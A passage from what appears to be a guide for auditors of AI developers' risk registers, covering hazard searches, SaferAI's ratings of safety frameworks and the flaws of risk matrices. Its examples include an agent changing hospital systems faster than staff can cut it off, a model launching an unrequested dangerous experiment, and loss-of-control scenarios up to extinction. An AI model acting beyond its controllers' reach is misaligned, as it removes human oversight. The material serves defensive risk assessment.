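|---|---|
| Not given | The team leaves the agent connected while it makes harmful changes |
| Given in the wrong situation | The team cuts it off halfway through an update, which leaves a hospital's schedule unusable |
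| Wrong timing | The team cuts it off after the changes have spread |
| Wrong duration | The team restores its access before anyone knows the cause |

According to *From Silos to Systems*, a full description has five parts: the controller, the command, the type of problem, the context and the hazard. The wrong-timing row would then read: "The security team cuts off the agent's access too late while the agent is changing several hospitals' systems, so the company can't stop the changes in time."

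The analysts can quantify "too late". If the team checks alerts every 30 minutes and needs ten more to decide, up to 40 minutes can pass before it acts. An agent that needs five minutes per hospital could change eight hospitals' systems in that time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as potentially the hardest problems to overcome, because an AI can act much faster than the people who control it.

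**4. Loss scenarios.** The analysts then ask why the team might act too late. Feedback may be missing when the team needs it, for example because the logs arrive an hour after the event. The team may misunderstand the system and believe the agent can only read files, even though an engineer widened its access in March. The decision rule may also be unsuitable because somebody wrote it for human staff, who work more slowly than the agent.

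The analysts can invert a hazard to get a safety requirement. In an example from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Under a second requirement, the system must detect any shortfall and then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover.

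For the hospital company, the session could produce this register entry:

| Field | New entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The maintenance agent changes hospital systems faster than the security team can stop it |
| Event | A mistaken change reaches several hospitals before anyone cuts off access |
| Consequence | Delayed operations harm patients |
| Proposed controls | A limit on how many systems the agent can change per hour; an automatic stop; logs the agent can't alter |
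| Source | STPA session of 4 May, third unsafe action; no test yet |

The company may already have had an entry for criminals who take over the agent, but that entry would not cover this case. Nobody has broken in, so stronger passwords would make no difference. The agent has permission for what it does, the alerts work, and the team follows its procedure.

STPA can still miss hazards. If the control diagram leaves out a second agent that a contractor installed, the analysts won't consider that agent's commands. The work also grows quickly. Ten commands and four types of problem give 40 combinations before the analysts consider context, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to mark most of them "not applicable".

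### Searching by the features of an AI system

Ziosi and colleagues describe aspect-oriented hazard analysis, a method that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025 specifically for AI. It starts with a taxonomy of the aspects of an AI system, such as capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). Analysts use these aspects and the system's context to look for critical risks, then trace how each risk could cause harm.

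At the laboratory, the model's relevant capability is planning experiments, its domain knowledge is microbiology, and its affordances include control of the robots. Analysts who worked through all three would have to ask what the model could do with that knowledge and those robots together. They would not need a past accident to prompt the question, because the taxonomy describes the characteristics of AI systems rather than the harm they have done. However, they could still miss a hazard that depends on an aspect the taxonomy omits.

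Affordances deserve an auditor's attention because developers tend to neglect them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many frontier safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and address affordances and the setting of use less systematically. A test of the model's knowledge of microbiology would give the same score before and after the company connected the model to the robots, even though the connection greatly changed the danger.

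Chin's seven dimensions of risk can also serve as prompts:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional |
| Competency | The model succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both together |
| Polarity | One agent or several |
| Linearity | A direct chain of events, or loops and interactions |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders too |
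| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of another effect |

Chin classifies CBRN risk as intentionally caused by humans, with a capable model and a direct path to harm. A team could start with its existing entry on customers who ask about pathogens and change one value at a time. Changing "intentional" to "unintentional" suggests an accidental release. Changing "humans" to "AI" suggests a model that starts a dangerous experiment without being asked. Changing "one agent" to "several" suggests two AI systems that each do something harmless but together produce a dangerous organism.

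Six dimensions have two values and one has three, which gives 192 possible combinations. Changing one value at a time gives only eight variations on any entry, some of which will make no sense. Because the exercise needs an existing entry to start from, it is better at widening a register than at finding an entirely new subject.

### Open-ended red teaming

Testers can search a model directly for hazards that no analyst has predicted. In open-ended red teaming, they attack the system to find its weaknesses without having to stay within a list of known risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers have both their own staff and outsiders do open-ended red teaming. The paper comes mostly from staff at SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management.

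Their example of what such testing could find is the effect of longer inputs. People who assess biological risk might look only at what a model learned in training. Once users can give it very long documents, the model can also become dangerously helpful by using knowledge from the conversation. The category of harm is the same, but the old assessment no longer covers all the ways it could happen.

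Campos and colleagues want red teams to have suitable expertise, enough time and access to the model, and a systematic way of exploring it. The developer should then analyze the red teams' findings in stages, starting with quick methods such as fishbone diagrams and doing a full analysis of findings that prove significant. They also argue that much of the other risk work can be done before the final training run, which leaves open-ended testing as one of the few tasks for the end. A developer that follows this advice has to protect the time for that testing, because delays before launch would reduce it first.

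A clean result from a red team can mean very little for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000 and the testers hold 1,000 conversations chosen at random. The chance that they see it even once is about 10%:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Skilled testers do better than chance because they look in promising places, but they choose those places based on what they already suspect. Testers also can't observe a hazard that appears only after a customer builds the model into another product.

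### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning covers hazards that don't exist yet. A small group regularly looks through research papers, product announcements and suppliers' plans for early signs of change, then works out what each could mean for the company. Ziosi and colleagues describe two kinds of scenario analysis that suit this work. One extends past trends into the near future, and the other uses imaginary but credible scenarios for the more distant future. The UK government's scenario exercises on AI, for instance, range from the gradual effects of adoption to global catastrophe.

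Scenarios are harder to use than to write. A prediction of "increasing automation of science" gives nobody a reason to change a register. A more specific prediction, such as "within 18 months, customers will be able to rent laboratories that run without staff", suggests an entry and a date to check whether it came true. An auditor can count how many predictions from two years ago led to an entry, a test or a decision to do nothing.

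### Whether two teams would find the same hazards

Studies of related methods suggest that one team's findings are a poor guide to another's. In 2009, Nada Shebl and colleagues published a test of failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists how each part of a system could fail. Two hospital teams analyzed the same process for giving drugs to patients, and most of the failures on each team's list were missing from the other's. Teams may well agree even less on unprecedented AI hazards, which are less familiar than drug procedures are to hospital staff, but this comparison of two teams can't establish that.

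Counting hazards is an unreliable way to choose between methods. An STPA team might report 120 unsafe actions and a SWIFT team 30 hazards, but if the same three controls would address 100 of the unsafe actions, the longer list is not four times as good. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar experts to each method and give them the same system and number of days. Assessors who didn't know which method produced which entry would then merge the duplicates. Even this comparison would not count hazards that every team missed against any method.

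Which methods a company used therefore matters less to an auditor than whether it used at least two with different starting points. A search that starts from the system's design and one that starts from a harmful outcome are less likely to miss the same hazards than two HAZOP sessions with the same people.

### What developers promise to look for

Few developers publicly commit to any search of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They rated each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they derived from Campos and colleagues' recommendations. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

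The criteria give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards can't be the only reason the scores were low.

On identifying unknown risks, nine of the twelve companies scored 0%:

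| Company | Score on identifying unknown risks before release |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% |
| G42 | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 7% |
| Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 0% |

Even the three scores above zero show very little, because 10% on SaferAI's scale means that a framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones. G42's score needs some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

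The overall scores barely reflect this weakness. Unknown risks make up 20% of the identification score, which is a quarter of the overall score, so they account for only 5% of the total. A company with the median score of 18% could introduce a perfect search for unknown hazards and still reach only 23%.

The nine companies that scored zero may still have ways of noticing new risks, because the criterion covers only a dedicated search before release. Meta scored 0% on it but 63% for monitoring new risks after release, far more than any other company. Under Meta's framework, the company holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios, and designs new assessments if they find any, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for this but noted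 that it didn't say how often the workshops take place.

The same comparison reports that Anthropic and OpenAI use adversarial testing and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), which could reveal unknown threats. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risk. None of this satisfied SaferAI's criterion. Bug bounties are a good way to learn about flaws in safeguards, but they give outsiders little reason to spend weeks investigating a kind of harm that the company hasn't named.

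OpenAI promised more in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI included a "dedicated workstream" for identifying and adding new categories of risk, and admitted that its categories were almost certainly not exhaustive. An auditor with access to OpenAI could ask what happened to that workstream, who worked on it and which hazards it proposed.

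The study's main limitation is that it scores published commitments rather than practice. A company could score 0% despite an excellent private search, or score well for a search it promised but never carried out. Stelling and colleagues declined to credit Anthropic for open-ended red teaming it described in 2022, because the framework didn't mention it and the company might have stopped. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, without judging the quality of the process.

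The study's 2026 revision has not closed this gap. It notes that Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after scoring ended, so Anthropic's scores apply to version 2.2, not the current one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine developers on risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received C+, Meta D+, xAI D−, and the other four F. Each grade combines six indicators, and the method differs from SaferAI's, so the grades can't show whether the search for unknown risks has improved since December.

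### Telling a search from a ritual

An auditor inside a company can go further than SaferAI and ask for proof that the company searched for unprecedented hazards. But a team that wants only to satisfy the auditor can hold a meeting and fill in a form without changing anything. Each kind of record has some value as evidence, but a determined company can fake all of them.

| Record | What it supports | How a company could fake it | How the auditor can check |
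|---|---|---|---|
| Dated worksheets | The team considered these questions by that date | Write them afterwards, perhaps with a language model | File histories, calendars and the time available |
| Outsiders among the participants | Someone with no stake in the project could object | Invite sympathetic people, or let them in for the last half hour | Who proposed each hazard, and what the outsiders received beforehand |
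| Rejected candidates with reasons | The team considered more than it kept | Add a few absurd candidates | Whether any were serious, and who judged them |
| Entries traceable to a session | The search changed the register | Write a session record for entries that already existed | Which came first |
| An independent repeat | How much a separate team finds that the first did not | Show the second team the first team's list | Whether the second team worked without it |

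Simple arithmetic can expose a false worksheet. If the HAZOP team says it answered all 700 questions in one three-hour meeting, it spent about 15 seconds on each. The team may have had good reasons to skip most of them, but it should record the skipped questions and the reasons in the worksheet. Identical wording in dozens of rows is another warning sign. A language model can fill in 700 rows in minutes, so a long and tidy worksheet is no longer good evidence of effort. A better test is to ask two participants separately what the team argued about, because people who spent three days on the robots will remember at least one dispute.

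The auditor should check how many hazards outsiders raised, what happened to each one, and whether the outsiders were free to tell anyone else, because their presence alone doesn't prove that they searched. Campos and colleagues say developers should commit not to interfere with or suppress third parties' findings. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% on that commitment. If a company can delete outsiders' findings, the absence of such findings from its final report doesn't show that there were none.

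Rejected candidates are probably the most informative of the company's own records. A real search produces some ideas that turn out to be impossible, trivial or already on the register, so a session in which all 25 candidates became new entries is suspicious. Either the team accepted everything or somebody deleted the rejected ideas. The reasons for rejection matter more than the number of rejections. An auditor can check "Containment engineer confirmed that the robots have no physical access to the sample store, 6 May", but "Considered unlikely", from a group with no biologist in it, is an opinion from people who may not know enough to judge.

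The auditor should trace records in both directions, picking new entries and tracing them to the sessions that produced them, then picking serious candidates from the sessions and looking for them on the register or among the rejections. At the hospital company, the auditor would trace the new entry to the third unsafe action in the session of 4 May, then to the control diagram, and confirm that the diagram matches the agent's current access. A company could write a false session record for an old entry, but saved versions of the register would show that the entry came first.

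Some honest searches find nothing new. If auditors treated every empty result as a failure, teams would learn to invent hazards, so a search that finds nothing should still pass if the records show that suitable people did serious work. But if several sessions in a row add nothing, it is worth changing the method or the participants before holding another.

An independent repeat of the search is the hardest of these records to fake, provided the auditor chooses the second team and doesn't show it the register. The repeat can cover just part of the company. For example, three people could spend two days on the laboratory robots. The overlap between their list and the first team's would give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, subject to the weaknesses of that method. A single serious hazard that the first team missed can be more useful than the estimate. If the second team lists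 accidental release as a hazard on its first morning and the company's worksheets don't include it, the auditor has a finding, even if the paperwork looked complete.

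## Scoring severity, irreversibility, uncertainty and confidence

Somebody has to score each hazard that a search adds to the register. If the board reads only the 20 highest-scoring entries, a catastrophic hazard with a low score gets little more attention than one missing from the register.

### Three entries on a five-by-five matrix

Many registers take their multiplied scores from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In the common five-by-five version, each is ranked from 1 to 5, so the scores run from 1 to 25. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, a paper on workplace safety, explains that designers then use the scores to sort the cells into bands, usually red for the highest risks, yellow for the middle and green for the lowest.

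Suppose an AI developer defines its ranks like this:

| Rank | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 2 | 1% | $100,000 |
| 3 | 10% | $10 million |
| 4 | 30% | $1 billion |
| 5 | 90% | $100 billion |

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. It is the average yearly loss over a very long period. Here are three entries on the developer's scale:

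| Entry | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0.1%) | 5 ($100 billion) | 5 | $100 million |
| B | 4 (30%) | 3 ($10 million) | 12 | $3 million |
| C | 3 (10%) | 4 ($1 billion) | 12 | $100 million |

Entry B scores more than twice as high as entry A, although A's expected loss is 33 times B's. Entry C has the same score as B and the same expected loss as A.

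The scores are misleading because ranks only give an order. Damage is 10,000 times greater at severity 5 than at severity 3, but the rank is only two thirds higher. An entry with a likelihood of 1 can never score more than 5, so at that likelihood an event that would kill everybody scores no higher than a $1,000 loss that happens nearly every year.

Adding the ranks would be better in principle. If every step on both scales multiplied the quantity by the same factor, a higher sum would always mean a higher expected loss. But most companies' scales have uneven steps. On this one, A would get 6 and B 7, so B would still come first.

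### Cox's results

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the standard criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He analyzed matrices mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. In many of the other pairs, both hazards get the same rating, as B and C do. Cox calls this "range compression".

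His most serious result is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when hazards' frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events happen less often. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the result, points out that such correlations are common because many situations combine a high chance of small losses with a low chance of large ones. An AI developer's register has this mixture, ranging from daily chatbot errors to engineered pandemics.

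A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the problem. Suppose it divides probability at 50% and loss at $50 million. A risk below both thresholds is "low", a risk above only one is "medium", and a risk above both is "high".

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 60% | $15 million | $9 million | Medium |
| In between | 35% | $40 million | $14 million | Low |
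| Rare and large | 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million | Medium |

The matrix gives the largest of the three risks the lowest rating, so a manager who used it to compare that risk with each of the other two would be wrong both times. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time on average.

These mathematical results show what can happen, but not how often companies make bad decisions because of a matrix. Cox noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions. But some of the difficulties he described turn up in practice. He warned that different users could give opposite ratings to the same risk. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that ratings of the same leisure or travel hazard could vary widely between assessors, even after long reflection. An article on oil and gas in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* reported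 that most of the papers it reviewed had coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

### How people read a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested matrices on 2,699 members of the UK public in two online experiments. The experiments used the likelihood categories of the UK's National Risk Register, in which each category covers probabilities about five times as high as the one below. Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more.

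In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers. People who read the same information in a short paragraph averaged 7.2, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. People who saw a matrix with larger cells towards the top right did slightly better than those who read the text.

The second experiment changed the labels on the axes. Some participants saw the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups had read that each level was five times the one below. Participants who saw the ranks 1 to 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, and those who saw 1 to 625 averaged 10.4. The improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues removed the questions that people could answer by reading a number off the axis. This was by far the largest effect in either experiment, and a company could make the same change in an hour.

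People with the better labels still got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. Most participants were not risk managers, and there were too few experienced users to show whether the changes help them.

The labels also have to match the quantities. If the AI developer used 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 on both of its axes, entry A would score 1 × 625 = 625 and entry B would score 125 × 25 = 3,125. B would still rank above A, because the labels increase fivefold with each step while severity on this developer's scale increases a hundredfold.

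Colour can also bias decisions about which risks to reduce. In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet for practitioners, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred reductions that changed a risk's colour, and that highly numerate people showed the strongest bias. A manager with money for one improvement might spend it on turning a yellow entry green, when the same money could have made a red entry much less dangerous without changing its colour. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. The study behind it was still under review when the leaflet was written.

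### Matrices as an aid to discussion

Many practitioners know about these flaws and still use matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who accepts that matrices can produce misleading ratings, finds them very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. Jordan, Mitterhofer and Jørgensen (2018), in *The interdiscursive appeal of risk matrices*, argue that matrices appeal to people in many fields because they connect specialist language with everyday language. A virologist and a finance director who may not understand each other's reports can still debate where a risk belongs on the matrix.

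Karlstad University's *GetRisk!* develops this use further. It is a group decision tool that adapts the matrix to show how each participant values the risks and the possible responses. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, the preferred practice is to treat red and green cells as indicators that help people decide, although companies often write them down as fixed rules.

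This is a good defence of the workshop but a poor defence of the ranked list it often produces. The board sees "12" and "5" without the argument that produced them. People also defend matrices as the only method available when data are scarce. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, rejects this because the ratings in a matrix are subjective judgements with all the usual weaknesses. Someone who can't tell whether an event has a 0.1% or a 10% chance also can't tell whether to rank it 1 or 3.

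*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 such problems and concludes that organizations should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. That would correct the arithmetic, but an expected loss is also a single figure and would still leave out several things that matter in a catastrophe.

### What a single score leaves out

| Field | Meaning | Question for entry A |
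|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How far people would be unable to restore what they had before the event | Could anyone repair the $100 billion of damage? |
| Uncertainty | The spread of values that the likelihood or severity could plausibly have | Is the chance 0.1%, or anywhere from 0.01% to 5%? |
| Confidence | The strength of the evidence and agreement behind the estimate | Does the 0.1% come from tests or from one person's guess? |

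Uncertainty and confidence are easy to confuse. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it has excellent evidence for the odds. An analyst might put the chance of a laboratory accident between 0.10% and 0.12%, using a model nobody has ever tested. The narrow range means the stated uncertainty is small, but the estimate deserves little confidence because the model is untested.

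### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Two events that each cost $100 billion can differ greatly in how reversible they are. Engineers can rebuild the grid within a few years of a cyberattack that destroys power equipment, but if an engineered pathogen establishes itself in wild animals, people may have to live with it permanently.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible decisions need extra caution. For example, a community deciding whether to build on a wild valley can wait and still build later, but it can't get the valley back once it has built. If people expect to learn more in the meantime, waiting has a value that an ordinary calculation of expected benefits leaves out. Economists call this option value, or more exactly quasi-option value.

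The argument applies to a developer that is considering publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is safe, in which case publication is worth $100 million, and a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability, in which case publication would cause $500 million of damage. Publishing today has a positive expected value:

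0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $500 million = $40 million

Waiting a year reduces the benefit to $80 million. If the company learned nothing during the year and published anyway, waiting would be worth only $22 million, so it should publish today. But if tests during the year would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, the company could publish only a safe one:

0.9 × $80 million + 0.1 × $0 = $72 million

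Waiting is now the better choice. The difference between $72 million and $22 million is the value of being able to act on what the tests reveal, which publishing today would lose. Henry's version shows that people who replace an uncertain future with its average will commit themselves too readily. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the calculation values every dollar equally.

Waiting is less valuable if the tests are unreliable, and adds no value if the company will learn nothing from it. Some dangers become visible only after release. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because patients may die while a useful medical model stays unpublished. The case for waiting therefore supports recording what the company expects to learn and by when, but not waiting indefinitely.

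A register could record recoverability in a field of its own, with a scale like this one:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The company can restore everything itself within a day | A wrong setting, with a working backup |
| Slow | Restoration takes months or outside help | Destroyed power equipment |
| Partial | Some of the loss is permanent | A power cut in which patients die |
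| None | Nobody can stop or undo the harm | A pathogen that has spread among wild animals |

The entry should also give the last moment when someone could intervene. For the developer whose model runs laboratory robots, that might be when the waste leaves the building. An auditor can check a claim of full recovery by asking when the staff last restored the system from its backup and how long it took.

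Work on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, shows how hard permanence is to measure. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. They graded these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, and proposed three categories:

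- "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people could contain with difficulty.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

All 12 scenarios involved damage of at least $30 billion, and four ended in extinction. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios had too little detail on persistence to measure it separately. Every scenario therefore has equal values on the two axes, and the graph can't show an event that is small but permanent, or severe but brief. Their idea of persistence is also narrower than irreversibility. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which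 doesn't include repairing the damage already done. A register that adopted the categories would still need a separate field for recoverability.

### Ranges and point estimates

Five experts estimate the yearly likelihood of entry A as 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The register lists the middle estimate, 0.1%. The average is about 1.1% because the highest estimate pulls it up. With damage of $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year on the middle estimate and more than $1.1 billion on the average.

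Neither figure is wrong, but a board that sees only "0.1%" won't know that one expert out of five thinks the event is 50 times as likely. The register should give the range and its source, because ranges can measure different things. The intervals in the Delphi study, for example, reflect disagreement and chance variation within a panel, so they can't show whether the whole panel is mistaken.

A range can also settle an argument. Even with the lowest of the five estimates, entry A's expected loss is $10 million a year, more than three times that of entry B. The likelihood at which the two would be equal is:

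$3 million / $100 billion = 0.003%

This is roughly one chance in 33,000 a year. To rank B above A on expected loss, a manager therefore has to argue that A is less likely than that, which can be debated without an exact probability.

### Recording confidence

The UK's National Risk Register assigns the reasonable worst case for each risk to a likelihood category such as "1–5%" or "5–25%", according to Sutherland and colleagues. A category represents uncertainty more honestly than a precise figure, but it is equally wide for every risk in it, whether the assessors used decades of flood records or made an educated guess. Readers therefore can't judge the quality of the evidence from the category alone.

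The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, separates confidence in a finding from the probability of an outcome. Under its 2010 guidance, report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. From these ratings they derive a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They express probability in terms with fixed meanings, such as "very unlikely" for a chance of 0–10%. They should include low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they included them.

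An AI developer could adopt this almost unchanged. The entry for an accidental release from the robot laboratory might read: "Likelihood not estimated. Evidence limited: no test of the full system. Agreement low: two biologists disagree about the containment. Confidence very low." This is more useful than a likelihood score of 1, which a reader could take to mean that someone had shown the accident to be rare.

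One risk of using the IPCC's practice in a register is that managers might treat low confidence as a reason to drop an entry. The IPCC usually has many studies of a question, but the hazards with the least evidence on a developer's register may be the newest ones. If managers drop these, they will lose the hazards that the confidence field should draw attention to.

### Whether to put probabilities on catastrophes

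AI developers disagree publicly about whether they can assign probabilities to catastrophic risks. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company had worked on quantifying risks for four years and had published reports on how likely it thought certain threats were, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. He called the process intricate. Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to assign precise probabilities to some catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta declined to discuss quantification in detail because he didn't want to be imprecise.

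Anthropic's and Google's positions are compatible as stated, since Anthropic didn't claim to be precise and Google didn't rule out rough estimates. Both leave open whether a rough estimate is better than none.

The main objection to rough estimates is that people forget how rough they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different subjects or divide a budget. There are no relevant historical data for loss of control. One risk may also be a family of interacting scenarios that no single probability describes. Asking more experts may not help. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander point out that using experts, combining their opinions and following a formal method all increase people's confidence in a safety analysis, and question whether that confidence is justified.

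The main argument for estimating likelihood in numbers is that ranks and words usually imply numbers anyway. A company that ranks the pathogen accident at 1 is claiming that it is less likely than every risk ranked 2 and, on this developer's scale, that its probability is 0.1%. An estimate of "0.01% to 5%, very low confidence" is a weaker claim than that rank. Words also imply numbers, but readers can disagree about which ones. One director can read "remote" as one in 100 and another as one in a million.

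One way to make an estimate easier to criticize is to divide it into steps. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025 and that researchers have applied to nine models of cyberattack risk. Analysts choose a representative attack, break it into a sequence of events and estimate each part as it would be without AI. They then use test results as a proxy for how much a model would change each part, and combine the parts into an overall estimate. A critic can then dispute one step, such as how often phishing emails succeed, and see how much the total changes. But errors accumulate. If a pathway has four steps and each estimate is three times too low, the result is 81 times too low:

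3⁴ = 81

The choice of measure can mislead people even when the probability is right. Banks often report value at risk, the loss they expect not to exceed in a given share of years, such as 99%. For entry A alone, that figure is zero because the event has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Conditional value at risk, an alternative, is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which is $10 billion for entry A. For entry B, both figures are $10 million. A developer that used only value at risk would therefore rank entry A, a $100 billion catastrophe, below entry B.

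According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice accepts risk estimates in qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative form, so a signatory may write "moderate" or give a percentage range. An auditor therefore can't cite the Code to demand a probability, but can ask what evidence supports a rating of "moderate".

### Quantitative risk tiers

Estimates have more effect when a company has decided in advance how it will respond to them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes dividing AI systems into categories by expected harm, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with fixed safeguards for each. For example, a system with an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and one with a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% respectively might make both systems unacceptable. The company would assign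 the system to a tier before training it, and again at set points through to its use by customers.

In their view, this approach works best for cyberattacks. Records of past attacks provide a baseline, and AI will probably cause small attacks on weak systems before large ones on strong systems, which gives analysts a chance to correct their estimates. It works poorly for loss of control, because the possible outcomes vary so much in severity.

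When risk tiers can't be defined numerically, Caputo and colleagues propose defining them by scenario. The complete harmful scenario would define the top tier, and partial signs of it would define lower ones. If that is also impossible, the company would base the tiers on the model's capabilities, as most developers do now. Scenario tiers are a sensible fallback for harms that build up gradually, but they offer less protection against a hazard whose first visible sign is the catastrophe.

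Tiers also don't remove uncertainty. If "unacceptable" starts at a 1% yearly chance, entry A is below the limit on the experts' median estimate of 0.1% and above it on their average of 1.1%. A company has to decide which figure to use before seeing the answers, or it can choose the one that gives the tier it prefers. The EU's Code helps by requiring the criteria for accepting a risk to include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around.

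Someone also has to choose the 1% limit. Caputo and colleagues call this choice an important political question that governments currently leave to the companies. An auditor can check whether a developer kept to its limit but has no professional basis for saying the limit is right.

### Comparing the remedies

A company can fix its scoring in several ways and still keep its register. It can set a severity floor, which gives every entry with the highest severity top priority, whatever its likelihood. It can also move these entries out of the main list and into a separate catastrophic register. It can use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Finally, it can make review mandatory for entries with a low confidence rating, so that they go to a senior committee regardless of their score.

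| Remedy | Effect on entry A | Effect on a severe hazard with no likelihood estimate | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity floor | Moves to the top of the list | Moves to the top of the list | Staff rate severity as 4 to avoid the rule |
| Separate catastrophic register | No longer competes with entry B | Gets its own discussion | Senior leaders read only the main register |
| Logarithmic scales | Ranks above entry B | None | The scale looks precise when the inputs are guesses |
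| Mandatory review of low-confidence entries | Reviewed if the evidence is weak | Reviewed | Staff claim medium confidence |

Logarithmic scales are the easiest remedy and the only one that corrects the arithmetic throughout the register. If each point stands for a factor of ten, the score is the sum of the logarithms of probability and damage. Entry A scores −3 + 11 = 8, and entry B scores about −0.5 + 7 = 6.5. The difference of 1.5 points correctly represents a risk about 30 times as large, but readers have to know the scale is logarithmic to see this. On the 100-point logarithmic scale that Stix and colleagues used, damage of $100 billion would score about 75 and damage of $10 million about 47, although the first is 10,000 times as large. The register should therefore show the money or the number of deaths beside the score.

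A severity floor is the best way to keep unprecedented hazards from being ranked too low, because it doesn't require a probability estimate. But it treats all catastrophes alike. If 30 entries reach the top severity, a far-fetched scenario gets the same priority as one that a red team has partly demonstrated, and the board still has to choose among them. Recoverability and confidence can help with that choice. A plausible, irreversible hazard with little evidence either way is a good candidate for research funding, while one supported by strong evidence needs controls immediately.

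A separate register makes sense if the same directors read both lists. Otherwise senior leaders may overlook the second list, as happened with pandemic influenza in Wales.

The most practical combination is probably a severity floor to select the catastrophic entries, a logarithmic scale to rank the rest, and mandatory review wherever confidence is low. No experiment has compared these combinations on real registers, so a company that adopts one should keep its old scores for a year to see which entries changed priority.

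### What the auditor should recompute

The auditor should replace the ranks with the quantities they represent and see whether the order of the entries changes. Checking the arithmetic behind a score, such as 4 × 3 = 12, achieves little.

| Recalculation | Example | What would be a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the entries by expected loss | A moves above B | The board never saw an entry that belongs near the top |
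| Repeat this with the high end of each range | A's expected loss rises from $100 million to $5 billion | Priorities depend on an estimate that nobody has defended |
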